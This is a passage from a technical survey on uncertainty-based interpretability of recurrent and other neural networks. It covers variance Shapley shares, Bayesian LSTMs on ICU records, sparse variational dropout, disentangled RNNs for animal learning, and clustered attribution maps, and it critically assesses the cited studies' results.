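The shares add up to −0.08, the full drop from 0.10 to 0.02. Suppose the predicted risk is 30% in all four cases, as might happen if A and B are repeat tests that confirm what the earlier ones found. Neither input then changes the prediction, so their prediction shares are both zero, but their variance shares remain −0.05 and −0.03.

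Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, give another example, in which one input affects only the variance. Let $X$ and $Z$ be random numbers between 0 and 1, and let the outcome $Y$ have mean $X$ and standard deviation $Z$. Ordinary Shapley values give $X$ all the credit for the prediction and $Z$ none, though $Z$ alone determines the spread of $Y$. Watson and colleagues use entropy as the payoff, so $Z$ gets credit too. With an ensemble or dropout, their method can also attribute epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to the inputs separately.

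Whether $X$ gets any credit in their example depends on what it means for an input to be absent. One option is to ask how uncertain someone who knew only the inputs in $S$ would be. That person learns a lot about $Y$ from $X$, so $X$ gets a share. The other option is to fill in the missing inputs with values from other cases and average the uncertainty that the model outputs. That average doesn't depend on $X$, so $X$ gets nothing. The second option is much easier to compute, and *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for multi-step forecasts. In that method, a negative share means that an input makes the forecast less uncertain than it is for the average case. For Gaussian forecasts, any input that affects only the mean gets exactly zero.

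Variance shares don't reliably show what a decision rests on. An input can determine the prediction and have no variance share, or have a large share and be irrelevant to the prediction. The opposite problem arises when the payoff is the variance of a probability. By Liu and Srivastava's approximation, that variance is $\hat y^2(1-\hat y)^2$ times the variance of the log-odds. An input that lowers the risk from 50% to 5% then appears to cut the uncertainty by a factor of 28, even if the variance of the log-odds stays the same.

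In a first test on handwritten digits, Liu and Srivastava found that the inputs' shares of the prediction differed from their shares of the variance. Their main experiment used about 60,000 stays in intensive care. The network predicted the risk of death within 48 hours from ten variables, and for each one it also received the time since the last measurement and a marker for whether the value was measured or filled in. For most variables, the variance share grew as the measurement got older, as one would hope. For blood pressure it shrank, and they do not know why.

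Liu and Srivastava also sorted the measurements by usefulness, classing a measurement as potentially avoidable if it had little effect on either the risk score or the variance. In a sample of patients at hour 72 of their stay, 44% of that hour's glucose readings met this standard, but none of the systolic blood pressure readings did. They acknowledge that they had no ground truth or fair baseline for comparison, and that this use of the method still needs clinical validation.

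The variance formula also covers only the draw of $z_t$ at the current step. It treats the hidden state, which already includes the random draws from earlier steps, as fixed. As with RETAIN, the method accounts for the last stage of the calculation but not the recurrent part. Liu and Srivastava call the uncertainty epistemic, although it comes from noise in the hidden state of a network with fixed weights.

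For forecasts of several steps, one must also choose whether to compute attributions for each step separately or for all steps together. An input can affect how the steps move together without changing the uncertainty at any single step. Koenen and colleagues constructed an example with such an input, and its attribution was exactly zero when each step was treated separately. They also compared DeepAR, a recurrent forecaster, with Chronos, a large pretrained model, on forecasts of electricity use. The two had nearly the same average error, but dependence between steps made up a much larger part of the attributions for Chronos.

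### Where uncertainty sits in models of health records

Variance SHAP looks at noise inside one network. Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records*, studied uncertainty about the weights. They trained 200 LSTMs to predict deaths in intensive care from the records of 46,520 patients at a Boston hospital. The networks differed only in their random seed, and by the usual measures they were almost interchangeable, with an average AUROC of 0.862 and a standard deviation of 0.003. For some individual patients, however, the predicted risk varied by as much as 57.5 percentage points between networks. (Later work computes attributions for each sampled network and compares them, which is the subject of a section below.)

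They then asked which part of a network should have a distribution over its weights. In these models an embedding layer turns each word, drug or lab result into a vector, the LSTM reads the vectors, and two further layers produce the prediction. On the Boston data, the best Bayesian version had distributions only in the embedding layer. Its score for precision and recall was 0.398, against 0.383 for the fully Bayesian version and 0.392 for the ensemble. On a second dataset, from hospitals across the United States, the fully Bayesian version scored slightly higher than the embedding version, 0.228 to 0.224.

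Where a model's uncertainty appears depends partly on which parameters the researcher gives distributions. If only the embeddings have them, all of the model's epistemic uncertainty will come from the embeddings of words, drugs and lab results, because the other weights are fixed. This makes the uncertainty easier to interpret, and Dusenberry and colleagues suggest using it to find the inputs that cause disagreement. But an LSTM with fixed weights may still have uncertainty worth measuring.

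They ranked the words in the clinical notes by the entropy of their embeddings. The word with the least uncertainty was "the", followed by "and" and "of". The most uncertain words included "labwork" and "anesthesiologist", which appear only a few hundred times in the training data. The network generally has narrower distributions for common words, but frequency doesn't fully explain the ranking. "Tracing" has the fifth-lowest entropy despite being about a quarter less common than the other words at that end of the list. It would be strange to conclude from a narrow distribution that predictions of death rest on the word "the".

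The results for groups of patients also need careful interpretation. Uncertainty rose steadily with age and was slightly higher for women than for men. The death rate followed the same pattern, and the networks disagreed more, on average, about patients who died. Older patients may have more predictions in the middle of the scale, where there is more room to disagree, so the variances alone don't show that the networks have trouble with age as an input.

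Networks in the ensemble that did better on men tended to do worse on women (correlation −0.44), which suggests that the networks differ in what they learned. The overall scores don't show this trade-off, and a hospital that trained a single network would get one version of it by chance.

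## The case that learned noise shows which internal parts carry information

The models of health records add noise to the importance of the inputs, but noise can also be added inside the network, to its weights, gates or hidden state. Suppose the training objective rewards noise in each of these parts as long as the predictions don't get worse. Parts that carry useful information should then stay precise, because noise in them would harm the predictions. If a part becomes pure noise and the predictions are as good as before, the network wasn't using it, and an explanation of how the network decides can leave it out.

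Using learned noise to find the parts of a network that carry information would save a lot of work. An LSTM layer with 128 units that reads 300-number word vectors has about 219,000 weights, too many for anyone to explain one by one.

The argument works only if the training objective pushes the network toward noise, which Heo and colleagues' objective does not do. Sparse variational dropout, which began as a way to shrink networks, has such a pressure. So do disentangled recurrent networks, which neuroscientists fit to animals' choices.

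### Weights that turn into noise

*Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks* (2017) introduced the method for networks that are not recurrent, and Lobacheva, Chirkova and Vetrov (2017), in *Bayesian Sparsification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, soon applied it to LSTMs. As in Fortunato and colleagues' network, each weight has its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, but the prior is log-uniform:

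$$p(|w|) \propto \frac{1}{|w|}$$

This prior treats all orders of magnitude alike, so a weight is as likely to lie between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.1 and 1. Under it, the penalty for moving away from the prior depends on $\mu$ and $\sigma$ only through the weight's signal-to-noise ratio,

$$r = \frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}$$

and is smallest when $r$ is zero.

If a weight hardly affects the predictions, training can raise its $\sigma$ to reduce the penalty. Once the noise is large enough to harm the predictions, training shrinks $\mu$ and $\sigma$ together, which keeps the ratio of $\mu$ to $\sigma$ low. A discarded weight can therefore end up with a tiny variance as well as a tiny mean, and would look precise if judged by its variance alone.

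After training, the method sets a weight to zero if the ratio of its squared mean to its variance is below 0.05, which happens when the standard deviation is more than about 4.5 times the mean. A weight with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a ratio of 0.01/0.25 = 0.04, so the method removes it. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.1, the ratio is 1 and the weight stays. Ordinary pruning, which removes the smallest weights, would treat the two alike because their means are equal.

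### Gates that stop varying

A year later, Lobacheva, Chirkova and Vetrov (2018), in *Bayesian Sparsification of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended the method from single weights to whole gates. They multiplied the signal entering each gate by an extra learned number $z$, with the same prior and the same cutoff as the weights. For the forget gate, leaving out similar multipliers on the inputs and units, this gives

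$$f_t = \operatorname{sigm}\left(z_f \circ (W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1}) + b_f\right)$$

If an element of $z_f$ is zero, that gate has the value $\operatorname{sigm}(b_f)$ at every step, whatever the text. If $b_f$ is 3, the gate stays at 0.95. The table shows the results on four tasks, with the candidate $g_t$ counted as a fourth gate. Higher is better for accuracy, and lower is better for the two language tasks.

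| Task | Original score | Score with gate multipliers | Original gates | Variable gates, no gate multipliers | Variable gates, with gate multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb), accuracy | 84.1% | 83.98% | 512 | 12 | 6 |
| News topics, accuracy | 90.6% | 88.41% | 2,048 | 62 | 39 |
| Next word, perplexity | 129.3 | 116.5 | 1,024 | 276 | 201 |
| Next character, bits | 1.454 | 1.425 | 4,000 | 1,560 | 1,563 |

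On film reviews, six gates are enough for nearly the original accuracy. The method removed 124 of the 128 units, and with them 496 gates. Ten more gates became constant in the four remaining units. The method also kept only one of the 300 numbers in each word vector, so every word reaches the LSTM as a single number, presumably something close to how favorable the word is.

The surviving gates also differ by task. Output gates matter a lot when the network predicts the next word, but hardly at all when it classifies a text. Lobacheva and colleagues explain that a language model has to store information about the whole text but output only what the current prediction requires. A classifier answers only once, at the end, so it doesn't need to limit its output at earlier steps. On character-level text the gate multipliers brought no gain, which they think is because the task is hard enough to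 require the whole gating mechanism. On word-level text the multipliers made more gates constant but raised the perplexity from 111.0 to 116.5.

The explanation for output gates sounds reasonable, but someone could have invented an equally reasonable one for the opposite result. In *Structured Sparsification of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2019) tested a consequence of the explanation. In the second layer of a language model, many units had only one variable gate, the output gate. With the other three constant, the cell drifts steadily in one direction until its hyperbolic tangent stays at 1 or −1. The unit's value is then plus or minus the output gate's value, so the unit has no lasting memory of its own and should respond only to recent words.

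A sensitivity test measured how strongly each unit responded to inputs at increasing distances in the past. Changing a word 20 to 100 steps back had little effect on the units with only an output gate but affected most of the units with all four gates variable. This is good evidence that the noise pattern revealed something about how the network works, because the test doesn't rely on the variances.

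The same gates also became constant when the researchers used an ordinary pruning method with no posterior and no noise, although a larger model had a slightly different pattern. So the structure isn't an artifact of the Bayesian method, and researchers can find it without that method.

Lobacheva and colleagues measured the 83.98% accuracy after removing the noisy parts, so it comes from a real intervention. But they intervened on a network trained with the penalty, while the 84.1% comes from a different network trained without it. The comparison shows that six variable gates are enough to classify film reviews, although the original LSTM may have used all 512.

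### An improper prior

If $\sigma$ is the width of an approximate posterior, a low ratio means that the data leave the weight's value uncertain. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, showed that this interpretation is generally invalid with the log-uniform prior. The area under $1/|w|$ is infinite near zero, so the prior can't be normalized into a probability distribution. Such improper priors are sometimes safe to use because the data can make the posterior proper. But a network with one weight set to zero still gives the training data some probability, so here the posterior also has infinite area near zero and is improper.

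One could cut the prior off at a very small and a very large value. Hron and colleagues tried this on a model with one weight and one observation. Depending on how they widened the limits, the posterior mean approached zero, any positive number they chose, or infinity, so the choice of limits is a substantive assumption.

They conclude that the method is a form of penalized maximum likelihood, like the lasso, which penalizes large coefficients, and that its uncertainty estimates don't have their usual meaning. The penalty increases steadily with $\mu^2/\sigma^2$, which may be why the method works well in practice. But without the Bayesian justification, the strength of the penalty can be any positive number. *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (2018) also calls inference with the log-uniform prior ill-posed, and proposes a proper prior with two levels.

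In reply, Kharitonov, Molchanov and Vetrov (2018), in *Variational Dropout via Empirical Bayes*, gave each weight a proper Gaussian prior centered on zero and let the data set its width, an older technique called automatic relevance determination. The penalty becomes

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log\left(1 + \frac{\mu_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

which again depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio. On handwritten digits, the new version kept one weight in 132 with an error rate of 0.76%, and the old version kept one in 136 with an error rate of 0.81%. So the improper prior was not essential to the results, and on this point the reply succeeds. It does give something up, since the paper that introduced sparse variational dropout had counted it an advantage that the prior was fixed in advance and not fitted to the data.

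The strength of the penalty remains a problem. For a larger image classifier, Kharitonov and colleagues multiplied the penalty by 0.05 in both versions to keep the network from underfitting, but Bayes' rule does not justify that number. Whether a weight turns into noise therefore depends on the penalty strength the researchers chose as well as on how much the weight helps the predictions.

### Useful parts that training discards

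A penalty that is too heavy can remove useful parts. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained a non-recurrent network with 50 hidden units to predict house prices in Boston. By the end of training, 39 of the units had no effect on the output. The fit to the training data first improved and then got worse, which suggests that some of those units had been contributing to the fit.

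To rule out a failure of the training procedure, the researchers generated data from a network whose weights they knew, and started training at those weights with very small variances. Training still discarded many of the units, and more of them when there was less data. With little data, an exact posterior would be very wide for the weights that connect the units to the output, but the approximate posterior was narrow and centered on zero for many of them.

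This happens because the penalty is summed over all of a unit's weights. Each unit in the Boston network has 13 incoming weights and one outgoing weight. If the outgoing weight settles at zero, the incoming weights no longer affect the output and can return to the prior, where they incur no penalty. The network loses the unit's contribution but avoids the penalty on 13 weights. A unit in the film-review LSTM has 1,712 incoming weights, so, other things being equal, the reduction in penalty would be much larger. *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2021) proves that as the number of hidden units goes to infinity, the penalty pulls every outgoing weight toward zero.

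Trippe and Turner used ordinary Gaussian priors, but they suggest that sparse variational dropout may be another case of overpruning. The first experiments on LSTMs give some support to this. Lobacheva and colleagues found in 2017 that weights could disappear before they had learned anything useful, so they also tried starting from networks that had already had some training. For a character-level language model, the starting point made a large difference:

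| Starting point | Recurrent weights set to zero | Bits per character (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 88.0% | 1.461 |
| Network pretrained without dropout | 60.0% | 1.414 |
| Network pretrained with dropout | 49.8% | 1.372 |

All three rows use the same task and penalty, yet the share of recurrent weights that look dispensable varies between half and seven eighths, and predictions got worse as the method removed more of them. On an easier task, scoring film reviews, the method removed more than 99% of the recurrent weights whatever the starting point, with little change in accuracy, so inferring that noisy weights are irrelevant is much safer there.

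### Channels that cost something to use

The methods so far put noise on fixed weights, and a precise weight doesn't necessarily carry any particular piece of information. In *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023) put the noise on the signals instead. To find out how animals learn from rewards, they trained recurrent networks to predict an animal's next choice and then examined the networks.

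Every signal in their network passes through a noisy channel. If $z$ is the number going in, the number coming out is

$$\tilde z \sim \mathcal{N}(m z,\ \sigma^2)$$

where training learns both the multiplier $m$ and the variance $\sigma^2$. The channel's cost at each step is the divergence of this distribution from a standard Gaussian:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(m^2 z^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

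With a multiplier of 1, an input of 1 and a variance of 0.01, the cost is ½(1 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.605), or about 2.31 nats. With a multiplier of 0 and a variance of 1, it is exactly zero. The output is then random noise that has nothing to do with the input. Miller and colleagues call such a channel closed, and one with a variance well below 1 open. (A weight with a signal-to-noise ratio of 100 has almost the same cost, 2.31 nats, under Kharitonov and colleagues' penalty.)

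Training minimizes the prediction error plus $\beta$ times the total penalty on the channels, so $\beta$ sets how much a signal must improve the predictions to be worth keeping. If $\beta$ is 0.003 and both terms add up over the same trials, the channel in the example stays open only if it improves the predictions by more than about 0.007 nats per choice, which is 1% of the uncertainty in a coin toss. If $\beta$ is 0.03, the threshold is 10%.

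The network's hidden state has five elements, called latent variables. A separate small network computes the next value of each one from seven inputs: the animal's last choice, the last reward and the five latent variables. Each input arrives through its own channel, which makes 35 channels for updates, and each latent variable passes through one more channel on its way to the next step. The noise variances of these 40 channels are a starting point for working out what information the network stores and what changes it.

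A closed channel in this design is much stronger evidence than a noisy attention score, because no information gets through it and so no later calculation can depend on what went in. An open channel is less informative because it shows only that a signal gets through. One has to plot the update rule to see what the signal does.

A closed channel also doesn't prove that its signal would have been useless. The design comes from variational autoencoders, networks that compress data through similar channels, and *Tackling Over-pruning in Variational Autoencoders* (2017) reports that inactive units in those networks are almost impossible to revive. A channel that closes early in training may therefore stay closed even if its signal would later have been useful enough to justify keeping it open.

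### Recovering known agents

Miller and colleagues first tested the method on artificial agents whose workings they knew. The task was a two-armed bandit, in which the agent repeatedly chooses left or right, and the chance of a reward on each side drifts over time. One agent used Q-learning. It keeps a running value for each side and updates only the side it has just chosen:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(a) + \alpha r$$

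Here $r$ is 1 for a reward and 0 for none. With their learning rate of 0.3, a value of 0.5 rises to 0.65 after a reward and falls to 0.35 without one.

A network trained on 1,000 sessions of 500 choices each had open channels for two of its five latent variables. These two variables rose and fell closely with the two Q-values. Each changed only after a choice of its own side, although the network had not been given this rule.

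The second agent was an actor-critic, which also has two variables. One tracks the average reward regardless of which side produced it. The other sets the preference for left or right, and its update depends on the choice, the reward and the average reward. The open channels matched these dependencies, with one latent variable receiving only the reward and the other receiving the choice, the reward and the first latent variable. The method also recovered a third agent, which keeps a single running count of evidence for left against right and stops once the count reaches a bound.

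These results are the best evidence for the argument, because the right answer was known and the two bandit agents differ in structure. Ordinary networks did less well. Gated networks with only two units often found the Q-learning solution, but they mixed the variables together on data from the other two agents. The main patterns of activity in ten-unit networks didn't match any agent's variables.

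The test was favorable in some ways, though. Half a million choices is a lot of data. The network also changes each latent variable by the rule

$$z_t = (1-w_t)\,\tilde z_{t-1} + w_t u_t$$

in which small networks compute $w_t$ and $u_t$. With $w_t = \alpha$ and $u_t = r$, this is the Q-learning update, so the design already contained the right kind of formula.

The result also depends on $\beta$. Miller and colleagues trained three copies at each of nine values between 0.00001 and 0.1. High values gave networks that were too simple and predicted less well, while low values gave networks that predicted well but had more open channels than the agent has variables and connections. Medium values gave networks with roughly the right structure, and one could identify these without knowing that structure in advance by choosing the simplest network among those that fit well. Miller and colleagues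 report that every network with the correct number of open channels also had the correct structure. This partly answers the worry that the structure depends on the random seed, at least for agents this simple.

### One rat, three models

Choosing $\beta$ is harder for real animals. Miller and colleagues used data from 20 rats on the same bandit task. Earlier researchers had developed a model by hand with three parts: a fast one that seeks rewards, a slower one that repeats past choices, and a very slow one that resembles the gambler's fallacy. With $\beta$ at 0.003, the disentangled networks predicted the rats' choices about as well as this model. At 0.001, they did slightly better, and about as well as an LSTM.

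They show three networks fitted to the same rat:

| $\beta$ | Latent variables in use | How the network works |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1 | One rule combines seeking rewards with repeating choices |
| 0.01 | 2 | A slower variable for repeating choices joins the first |
| 0.003 | 3 | A very slow third variable changes how the other two update |

Choosing the simplest network with a good fit doesn't settle whether the rat keeps track of one thing, two or three, because the average fit across rats was still improving at the lowest $\beta$ Miller and colleagues tried. The third network also differs from the handmade model in that its slow part affects how the other variables learn, instead of affecting the choice directly. Miller and colleagues recommend fitting several copies at several values of $\beta$ and inspecting them to see which, if any, are useful. This is a sensible way to look for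 hypotheses, but it relies heavily on the inspector's judgment.

Later work found that the latent variables that help to predict choices also contain information about dopamine. In *Simultaneous modeling of behavior and dopamine with disentangled RNNs*, Jain, Daw and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the choices of mice, froze it, and then trained a small second network to predict the animals' dopamine signals from the latent variables and the current choice and reward. The second network's mean squared error was 1.66, against 2.22 for a baseline that used only the current trial and 1.67 for a Q-learning model fitted to the dopamine signals alone.

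Jain and colleagues also stress that the same latent variables had open channels for choices and for dopamine. This overlap is weaker evidence, because the latent variables behind the closed channels had never needed to carry information. Although those channels were reopened before the dopamine network was trained, the variables behind them probably held little that it could use.

*Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* describes a disentangled network fitted to 41 people who performed a more complex task in a brain scanner. The network reproduced how they learned, using a small set of latent variables that matched the structure of the task. However, it was first trained on synthetic data from a handmade model of the participants, so some of that structure may come from the handmade model.

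*IBCircuit* (2026) applies the same principle to networks that are already trained. It distorts the flow of information inside a model to find the smallest set of components that reproduces the model's behavior on a task. This comes closer to explaining an existing network, because the network doesn't have to be built with noisy channels from the start.

### Reading off a finite automaton

Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration with Finite-State Probabilistic RNNs*, put the noise on the step from one hidden state to the next. Their network has $k$ learned state vectors, $s_1$ to $s_k$. At each step an ordinary recurrent cell computes a vector, and comparing it with the $k$ states gives each one a probability $\theta_i$. The network then adds random noise $\gamma_i$ and mixes the states:

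$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp\left((\log\theta_i + \gamma_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((\log\theta_j + \gamma_j)/\tau\right)}, \qquad h_t = \sum_i \alpha_i s_i$$

The learned temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the network mixes the states. If nearly all the weight falls on one state, the network behaves like a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states according to the symbols it reads. One can then draw the automaton as a diagram with a probability on each arrow.

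To test whether the diagram would be correct, Wang and colleagues trained a network on strings of 0s and 1s that follow a known rule: an odd run of 1s must not be followed by an odd run of 0s. For example, 100 is allowed and 10 is not. The network used five of its ten available states, and the diagram they extracted was the correct automaton.

The probabilities also tracked the progress of training. After 50,000 training steps, the extracted diagram was already correct, but one of the arrows had a probability of only 53%. After 250,000 steps, nearly all the arrows were close to 100%. Noise in a transition indicated that the network hadn't fully learned the rule. The temperature by itself was a poorer guide, because it went from 1 to 1.61 even though the transitions had become almost deterministic.

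In another test the rule was random, so the right answer included noise. A network with six states gave a probability of 0.29 to a transition whose true probability was 0.30, after the researchers merged duplicate states. Before training, they had fixed half of the states as "accept" and the other half as "reject", so part of the structure was not learned.

Such a diagram cannot fully describe every network of this kind. Wang and colleagues extracted automata from networks without a separate memory cell. For the heartbeat and film review tasks, they used LSTMs, whose cell $c_t$ passes from step to step without going through the finite states, so a diagram of the states would leave out whatever the cell carries. They report accuracy and calibration on those tasks, but no automata.

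There is also no penalty here for using a state, unlike in the disentangled networks. The network left five of its ten states unused in this one example, but nothing in the training discourages extra states, so a larger $k$ or another seed could produce duplicates that someone has to merge by hand.

### From a model of behavior to the animal

All these networks are easier to interpret because people designed them to be. That suits the aim of building a network people can understand, but it limits what we can learn from the noise about other networks. The LSTM that Miller and colleagues fitted to the rat data predicted choices about as well as the disentangled network, but the noisy channels don't show how the LSTM does this. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) reports that equally accurate recurrent networks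 can have very different internal solutions.

Researchers can also make such models readable without noise. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* describes networks with one or two units that predicted animals' choices better than every classical model in the comparison. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* represents the animal with a short program instead of a network. Its method, DataDIVER, searches for these programs, and the ones it found beat the best handmade models on data from people, rats, flies and monkeys.

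Because many methods predict behavior well, it matters whether they produce similar models. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) compares two automated methods, DisCo and GeCCo, on the same behavior. In a planning task, DisCo's model kept an explicit balance between planning ahead and repeating rewarded actions, and added a bias against repeating the previous first move if it hadn't been rewarded. GeCCo's model dropped the balance and had no direct mechanism for the effect of the last outcome. The two methods' models were more similar in a learning task. Both included forgetting, but one applied it only to the options the participant hadn't chosen, and the other applied it to all options.

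Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the model their method finds may not be the mechanism in the brain, and they describe such systems as generating hypotheses without testing them. This limitation applies to any method that uses only behavior, because different mechanisms can produce the same choices.

Still, we can learn something true about the brain from a model fitted to behavior. In *Setting up for failure*, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) trained recurrent networks to reproduce both the correct responses and the characteristic errors of people and animals in a cognitive task. The networks' activity matched qualitative features that other researchers had reported in recordings from macaques. Errors are useful because they rule out mechanisms that would solve the task too well.

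With a disentangled network, researchers can test the network's hypothesis more directly. They can set a latent variable to zero on some trials and record how the network's choices change. If a group of neurons in the rat's brain carries the same variable, silencing those neurons on the same trials should change the rat's choices in the same way.

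## The case that disagreement among sampled networks shows the strategies they use

The 200 LSTMs that Dusenberry and colleagues trained on hospital records were almost equally accurate, yet they disagreed widely about some patients. Even two networks that predict the same risk may do so for different reasons, one because of the coma score and the other because of blood pressure. This difference might show in their attributions, though not in their predictions. If we compute an attribution for each sampled network and the attributions fall into distinct groups, the networks may have learned distinct strategies.

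Attributions are convenient for comparing networks because the coma score is the same input in every network, while unit 17 can have a different function in each.

### From one explanation to many

For fixed weights $\omega$ and an input $x$, most attribution methods always return the same list of scores, $R_\omega(x)$. For an image, this list is a heat map. If the weights are random, the map is random too. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define the explanation distribution $Q_x$ by

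$$Q_x(A) = q\left(\{\omega : R_\omega(x) \in A\}\right)$$

where $q$ is the approximate posterior and $A$ is any set of maps. The probability of a kind of map is thus the total probability of the networks that produce it. In practice, one draws 100 networks and computes 100 maps. If 30 of them give the first word of a sentence the highest score, the estimated probability of such a map is 0.3.

Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, summarize these maps in several ways, the simplest of which is averaging. If each map consists of gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each input, the average map is also the gradient of the average prediction. They prove the same for two related methods. This equivalence generally fails for LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on random variations of the input.

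An average can hide disagreement, so Bykov and colleagues also take percentiles at each pixel. The 5th percentile gives an "intersection" map, in which a pixel scores high only if about 95% of the networks give it a high score. The 95th percentile gives a "union" map, in which high scores from about 5% of the networks are enough.

Because these percentiles treat every pixel separately, they can miss the pattern that would indicate different strategies. Suppose that in one collection of networks, half give input A a score of 1 and input B a score of 0, and the other half do the reverse. In a second collection, each network's two scores are independent coin flips between 0 and 1. Both collections have averages of 0.5, an intersection map of zeros and a union map of ones. They differ only in how the two scores are related. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists as an open question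 whether an attribution should be a distribution, and what the distributions of the individual scores would then mean.

Clustering uses the relations between scores. Bykov and colleagues shrink the maps, link each one to its nearest neighbors, and look for groups with few links between them. They found seven clusters when they tried this with a small dropout image classifier on a picture of trousers. They treat each cluster's average map as a strategy, and the share of maps in the cluster as the strategy's strength.

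### Digits, tumors and watermarks

To test the summaries, Bykov and colleagues pasted handwritten digits onto random photographs. Only the digit is relevant to the label, so a good map should highlight it. They used 10,000 test images, with 100 maps for each, and sampled networks in three ways. The table shows two of these, an ensemble of 100 separately trained networks and Monte Carlo dropout. AUC is the probability that a random digit pixel scores higher than a random background pixel. The last two columns give the share of positive relevance that falls on the digit.

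| Summary | AUC, ensemble | AUC, dropout | Share on digit, ensemble | Share on digit, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Intersection | 0.16 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Union | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

Bykov and colleagues conclude that the union map shows everything the networks have learned about the digit, while the intersection map shows a small, reliable core. But the intersection map's AUC of 0.16 is far below chance, which is odd for a map of the most reliable features. The likely reason is that relevance can be negative. If digit pixels have positive scores in some networks and negative scores in others, while the background stays near zero, the 5th percentile will be mostly negative on the digit and the 95th mostly positive. The union map would then do well simply because the scores vary most on the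 digit, even if all the networks use the same strategy. Ranking pixels by the absolute value of their relevance would help to settle this.

Bykov and colleagues also sampled networks by dropout from VGG16, a standard image classifier. In a picture of a cat, the intersection map highlighted the eyes and nose, and the union map added the whiskers. Another VGG16 network, trained to detect cancer in images of lung tissue, classified 87% of test images correctly. The AUC, which here measures how well a map picks out cancer cells that pathologists had marked, was 0.65 for the ordinary map, 0.61 for the 5th percentile and 0.72 for the 95th. They suggest union maps for screening, where the main danger is missing a small tumor, and intersection maps for directing a pathologist to the most certain evidence. These uses are sensible, but overlap with a tumor doesn't prove that the classifier relies on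 it, as with the brain scans in Akter and colleagues' study.

The watermark experiment reveals more about what a network relies on. In a standard set of photographs, many horse pictures carry a photographer's watermark, and earlier researchers had found that classifiers use it to recognize horses. The watermark stood out even in the intersection map, so at least 95% of the sampled networks gave it high relevance. The same happened in another image collection with Chinese-language watermarks and the labels "carton" and "monitor". This agreement makes it unlikely that the watermark's relevance is an accident of one noisy map. However, all the sampled networks for each collection came from a single trained network with different units switched off. The result is good evidence about that network, but another network trained on the same photographs might not use the watermark.

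### The preprint and the published version

Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) made a stronger claim in a preprint with the same title. In its abstract, they reported discovering that Bayesian networks "implicitly employ multiple heterogeneous prediction strategies." The abstract of the 2025 version describes the method only as exploring how explanations vary across posterior samples and possibly helping to visualize their stability.

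Bykov and colleagues also qualify their claims in the published version. They no longer assume that the clusters correspond to separate peaks of the posterior, do not claim to have found the true modes of decision, and note that their conclusions depend on the chosen approximation. The revision is incomplete, since the introduction still contains the old sentence about heterogeneous strategies. The scores for the digits and the lung tissue are the same in both versions, apart from rounding, so the main change is in how Bykov and colleagues interpret them.

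A more recent experiment supports the cautious wording. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, studied a network that identifies voltage disturbances in a power grid. They sampled weights using the Laplace approximation, which places a single Gaussian around the trained weights, and computed attributions by occlusion. Occlusion sets one stretch of the signal at a time to zero and measures how much the probability of the class falls.

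For one signal, they sorted 500 maps into five clusters. All the sampled networks classified the signal correctly, but the clusters highlighted different parts of it. A single Gaussian has one peak, so these clusters cannot be separate peaks of the posterior. From one cluster to the next, the relevance moved gradually away from the true disturbance. K-means clustering always returns as many groups as the user requests, so the five clusters may be sections of one continuous range.

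### A bound on the error

How close is a summary of the sampled maps to the one that the exact posterior would give? Let $P_x$ be the explanation distribution under the exact posterior, and let $\gamma$ turn a map into a single number. Write $\hat{m}$ for the average of this number over $S$ sampled maps, and $m$ for its expected value under $P_x$. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the gap between the two, which fails with a probability of no more than $\delta$:

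$$|\hat{m} - m| \;\le\; \underbrace{W_1(P_x, Q_x)}_{\text{approximate posterior}} + \underbrace{D\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2S}}}_{\text{finite sample}}$$

Here $D$ is the largest possible distance between two maps. The first term on the right is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance the maps must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. It measures the error from approximating the posterior. The second term is the error from drawing only a finite number of networks.

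The proof assumes independent draws from $q$, a limited range of possible maps, and a summary $\gamma$ that never changes by more than the map does. Averages meet the last condition. Variances and percentiles need separate analysis, and the bound doesn't cover clusters either. But the argument about strategies depends much more on these summaries than on averages.

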